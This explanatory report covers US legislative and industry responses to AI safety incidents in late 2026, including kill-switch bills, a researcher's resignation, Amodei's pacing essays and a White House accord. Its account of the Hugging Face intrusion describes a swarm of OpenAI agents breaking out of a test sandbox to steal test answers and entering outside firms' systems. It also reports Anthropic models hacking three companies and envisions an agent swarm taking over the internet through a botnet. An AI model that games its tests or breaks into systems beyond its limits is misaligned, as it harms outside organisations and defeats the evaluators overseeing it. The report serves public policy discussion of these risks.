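Two days later, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The FRONTIER Act would give the government authority to order a shutdown but wouldn't explicitly require companies to build the means to carry one out. The two bills could therefore work together, though neither would help much with a model that people had already downloaded.

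Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed the most restrictive bill, which would ban superintelligence. The other bills are intended to make it safer for companies to keep building more capable systems. Under a ban, regulators would need a test for superintelligence that they could apply before a developer finished building it, and researchers have not agreed on one.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and the FRONTIER Act had not reached a floor vote. Any bill not enacted by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

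## July to December 2026: company leaders call for a slower pace and Congress responds

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an unidentified intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own AI agents had done it. Within two months, the heads of the leading developers were saying that AI should advance more slowly, and Donald Trump was calling the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax."

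### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had been testing agents that ran on two of its models, one of them an unreleased prototype. The test ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from outside computers. Lau and colleagues reported in their July roundup that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. According to Brumfiel in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, more than a thousand agents organized themselves, more or less elected a leader and tried to steal the answers to their test from Hugging Face. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Brumfiel that the agents understood they were cheating and "just did not seem to care." The agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal, another technology firm.

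On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

No federal AI law required OpenAI to tell Congress what had happened, and the published accounts mention no private notice to members before July 21. Anyone in Congress who wanted the facts had to follow the companies' posts, including a technical timeline that Hugging Face released on July 27. House Democrats sent OpenAI written questions in August. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 more in September and said that a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee would investigate. Hawley called the test, and OpenAI's reported failure to act when it discovered the problem, "reckless." Written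 questions get the company's own account, but senators could also directly question the outside researchers who had investigated the attack.

Companies soon used the incident in their lobbying. Hugging Face had contained the breach with the help of an open Chinese model. Nvidia cited this as evidence that defenders need open tools, and on July 28 Jensen Huang promoted open models in meetings with Senators Warner, Schiff and Cruz. Three days later, a group of watchdog organizations cited the attack when it asked Congress to investigate.

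### A researcher resigns

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reported that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's research on alignment, or making models act as people intend. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent, though he considered current models fairly low-risk.

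Coxon's claims about Anthropic were milder than much of the reaction. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but was worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. He wanted the companies to coordinate and perhaps to pause for a while. Coverage of his posts mentions no request to Congress. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested. He therefore had no shares that would gain value if he made the company's technology sound powerful.

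Members of Congress replied within a day. Ted Cruz said on the television show *The View* that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning." Ted Lieu called it "exhibit number 739" for his bill requiring a way to shut models down. Lori Trahan said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines," according to the International Business Times article *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

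On September 10 Semafor reported that Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, were negotiating a safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation. They were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in November 2023, so Cruz was the only newcomer. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) therefore gave Coxon too much credit when it said he had brought the three senators together after a decade of hearings had failed to.

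### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

The day after Coxon's posts, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation." The same day, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote publicly in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the United States "needs mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and that "Congress should act before it adjourns." Capability-based rules apply to a model because of what it can do, the kind of threshold Altman had preferred in 2023.

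Lehane wanted the law to cover testing, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reports, and to set common measures of how far AI has come in improving itself. He said it should apply only to the "handful" of well-funded laboratories with the most capable models. He also wanted compatible international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

One of his proposals would require a developer to notify another organization promptly in writing if a model broke through that organization's security during a test and accessed its protected systems or data. This requirement would have applied to OpenAI in July. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion without knowing that the intruder was OpenAI.

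The appeal also shows a change in OpenAI's position on state laws. In March 2025 the company had asked the White House to shield it from state laws. It now endorsed four more California bills, and Lehane admitted that it had declined to support some of them before the recent jump in capabilities. He hoped that states would settle on similar rules, which Congress could then adopt. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) had already called this approach "reverse federalism" on July 15. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in the next day, so the intrusion can't explain that part of the change.

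But OpenAI did not endorse a federal bill, although the FRONTIER Act had been public for seven weeks and contained most of what Lehane listed. He wrote only that "several serious frontier safety proposals" were taking shape and that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar." Members of Congress could not tell from the post whether OpenAI would back a particular text, with its penalties and emergency powers.

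### Amodei's essay and the replies

On September 12, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody assigned them and had sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could, in six to twelve months, take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

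He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast unchecked AI could progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones where they could verify compliance.

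Amodei did not propose to halt training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made "little sense" because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now considered models a "gold mine" for that research and thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all posted their agreement the same day, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and he also promised to let in outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right," but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that this did not commit him to any policy.

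| Who | Date | Request to government | Own commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | September 8 | None reported | Resigned |
| OpenAI (Lehane) | September 9 | Pass mandatory national rules before Congress adjourns; develop shared tests for when to slow or stop | Work with rivals on voluntary standards; slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough |
| Amodei | September 12 | Require all frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators; support coordination that is now legally difficult; negotiate with other governments | Admit embedded evaluators immediately |
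| Altman | September 12 | None reported in his reply | Admit embedded evaluators |
| Musk | September 12 | None reported | None reported |
| Hassabis | September 12 | None reported | None reported |

The companies most needed Congress for the second step. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging," presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit output. He also wanted companies to start on voluntary standards at once because "passing laws can take time," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He still favored strict chip controls on China.

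Musk soon qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he doubted research would slow, but said companies could keep new abilities from the public. That is a much weaker measure than slowing research. Withholding models from customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models behind it was an unreleased prototype.

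Some critics took the warning seriously but objected to who was giving it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but concluded that governments, not Amodei, should set the pace.

### Trump and Congress respond

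Trump rejected the idea on September 14. He called the takeover scenario a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." The question implies that the executives had some other purpose, or that they did not expect strict rules. But nobody had asked for ruinous rules, and a company can sincerely want a rule that it expects to survive. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," since their rivals would slow down too.

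House Speaker Mike Johnson told NBC on September 13 that Congress could not rush AI legislation. His schedule for the House left little time for it, with one working week remaining before a recess that would last until after the elections.

Senator Mark Warner argued on PBS News that the United States could strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said in an interview with Fadel that Congress had received a "wake-up call" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders says Congress has gotten a 'wake-up call'*, 2026). Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, told ABC15 that companies "want regulation." He said executives could put in safeguards themselves, but "we can't count on them to do that."

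Greg Casar, who was about to introduce a ban on superintelligence with Sanders, was harsher. In KMUW's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, he called voluntary restraint a "pinky promise" that companies could revoke. He hoped that American rules would lead to an agreement with China, like those the United States had made with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons. But Beijing first responded by dismissing the American executives' warnings as "fearmongering," according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

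Sanders also arranged a closed briefing for senators of both parties that week. The announced speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. None of them worked for a frontier developer. In an interview afterward for *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), Tegmark said that concern was finally breaking through in Washington. He called for an "FDA for AI," an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Tegmark was a speaker at the briefing and a longtime campaigner, so he was not a neutral judge of how it went. His impression is hard to check because there is no public transcript.

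Politicians, celebrities and religious leaders also met in Washington that week for the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders warned that AI smarter than people would escape human control. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, attacked the arrogance of the people building it. The two men agree on little else, which helped the event get attention.

Huang gave the opposing view on David Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. He said he understood why the developers had their "hair on fire," but he would bet money that they could have every one of these incidents under control in the future. That forecast is reasonable for any single type of break-in, since engineers can disconnect a test environment from the internet. Amodei worried that models would get better at escaping faster than companies learned to contain them.

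### The White House accord

The administration had been preparing its own voluntary rules since the summer. On July 27 The Information reported that the White House had sent frontier developers a draft of the testing standards Trump had ordered in June, and the companies were commenting on it. The draft was not public. On September 9 more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, writing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that it "must be public and should be developed in a transparent manner." The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

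On September 29, after a private lunch at the White House, Trump and six executives signed a different document, a one-page accord. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Associated Press later listed Altman instead of Brockman, but reports from the time name Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

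The accord describes four layers of protection that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a closing passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

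On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. The order defines the new term exactly as the law defines AI, so the term covers even a spam filter. This makes it harder to talk about what Sanders and Casar want to ban.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the industry would police itself. When a reporter asked why the rules weren't tougher, he said the executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Johnson, who was at the lunch, stressed that the accord was voluntary. Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

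Supporters outside the government were more guarded. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, two technology executives said they liked the accord's structure, which resembles how companies already manage financial risk. One of them, Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure, said it would work only if auditors could see the records, including those showing what data developers had used to train a model and what the model did after release. Zuckerberg described the accord as a starting point for industry standards.

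In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official on the government committee that reviews foreign investments examined the pact's wording. The pact says that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and its only firm promise, which uses the word "will," is to hold meetings. The former official argued that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a binding agreement because nobody can show that a company has violated terms worded that way.

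Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said that the accord let companies define safety for themselves and set no consequences for a breach. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, pointed out that it did not mention pacing, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The outside auditor in the third layer is also weaker than the evaluator Amodei proposed, who would work inside the company and watch models during training.

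The same week, OpenAI announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns. The decision suggests that a developer can restrain itself without a law, but the public learned about it because OpenAI chose to announce it. If another company had similar test results and released its model anyway, the accord would not guarantee that anyone outside the company would find out.

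Amodei treated the accord as one step. In late November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord had "advocated similar steps" to his own first step. He then outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. He still opposed a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also opposed broad preemption of state laws, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz welcomed much of the outline but thought Anthropic's best practices were still "woefully inadequate," so persuading rivals to copy them would not make the race safe.

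### Plans for the new Congress

The Democrats' victory in November shifted the discussion from what executives would accept to what congressional committees could demand. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked that the printers would "need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Lau and colleagues reported in their November roundup that incoming committee chairs had promised to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and how the administration approved chip exports.

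Don Beyer, the California Democrat George Whitesides and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran lead the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. After an incident, members would quickly call their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, work out what had happened and advise Congress. This would have been useful in July. But a caucus has no subpoena power, so if a company holds the facts, the caucus will depend on what the company is willing to tell it.

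A special committee would have that power. In the House, Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, are leading the push for a select committee, a panel the chamber creates to handle one subject. Foster told Politico that AI is often the top issue for voters in his district. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee with members from both chambers. He lost his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership on December 1, and Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea.

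Committee chairs who already oversee part of AI have good reasons to object to a new panel, apart from protecting their jurisdiction. The panel would have to hire staff and learn the subject, while existing committees could start work in January. But a company would find it harder to give each panel a partial answer if it faced one committee with a full-time technical staff. Neither side's proposal settles whether the new body could write bills or only investigate, which would matter a great deal to the chairs.

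Congress needs less agreement to investigate than to pass a law. Members have not decided whether a federal law should override state laws, and Trump can veto any bill they pass. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that she was still more optimistic than a year earlier, because the public was paying attention and state laws were increasing the pressure. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats match their proposals to the legislative framework the White House had published in March, though he acknowledged that this might not satisfy their voters.

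### Huang's testimony

Huang appeared before lawmakers twice in early December, once in private and once at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on December 3. Members wanted to know whether his affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset could have helped powerful chips reach China. The Associated Press reported that he did little to ease their concerns.

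Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang's actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to pass laws. She was generalizing to the whole industry, but one executive's conduct is poor evidence about whether OpenAI or Anthropic tests its models properly. Warren had distrusted technology executives for years and had objected to Schumer's closed forums in 2023, so her reaction doesn't show a change in attitude.

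Better evidence comes from members who had been friendlier to Nvidia. Before Huang testified, the company announced that it would make some overseas customers verify where its chips were. Congress kept working on legal restrictions anyway. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House leaders of the two parties, supported adding chip controls to the annual defense bill. Two months earlier, Johnson had been at the White House for an accord that relied on the signatures of Huang and others. On chips, at least, he no longer thought the companies' voluntary measures were enough.

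### What moved members of Congress

Company heads had Washington's attention in September, but they probably didn't cause most of the activity there, given the order of events. Warner, Lieu, Moran and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced their bills between July 21 and 23. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on September 3. Reports of the talks among Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune came out two days before Amodei's essay, and the sources in those reports named Coxon as the main reason for the talks. Most members who spoke up after the essay had already wanted regulation, as Lieu implied with his joke about exhibit 739.

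In 2025, Cruz led the campaign to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. On *The View*, he recalled interviewing Musk on his podcast that year and asking for the odds that AI would destroy humanity. Musk told him 10 to 20 percent. Cruz said the answer had alarmed him, but he began working on a safety bill with Klobuchar only after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. This suggests that a famous executive's warning was not enough to change his course.

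Outsiders had not become more persuasive either. In 2024 Tegmark complained that academics could hardly make themselves heard over company lobbyists. He gave senators much the same warning in September 2026, and this time he thought they listened. The summer's incidents are a likely explanation. Before July, members who worried about loss of control had to rely on laboratory experiments and arguments about the future, but afterward they could cite companies whose systems AI agents had broken into.

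Voters may have mattered as much. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and every House seat was on the ballot seven weeks after Trump's hoax remark. Coxon also had help from researchers at non-profits, who spread his posts. Some of them worked at groups whose funders have ties to effective altruism, and critics called the resignation part of a coordinated campaign. Coxon said he had made the decision alone and asked for advice afterward. Even if the publicity was organized, earlier resignations over safety had reached far fewer people.

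The executives may have had reasons of their own to speak when they did. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto points out that two American companies were well ahead of everyone else by September, so a slowdown would have put less of the American lead at risk. Both were also preparing to go public, and another incident like July's could have been very costly to them.

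The executives' statements still weakened one argument against new rules. In 2025 a senator who opposed new rules could say that the industry thought the rules would let China win the AI race. That was harder after September 12, because the heads of four leading developers had said they wanted to slow down, and Kelly could tell viewers in Arizona that the companies themselves were asking for rules. Trump had to dismiss the request by questioning the executives' motives. But the clearest result of their appeal was an agreement with the president that required nothing from Congress.

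A researcher could learn more from the list of members who sponsor frontier AI bills. If the July attack mattered most, new sponsors should have appeared from late July onward, including members who had previously shown little interest in the subject. Coxon's effect would be almost impossible to separate from Amodei's, because only four days passed between them and the House left for recess soon after.
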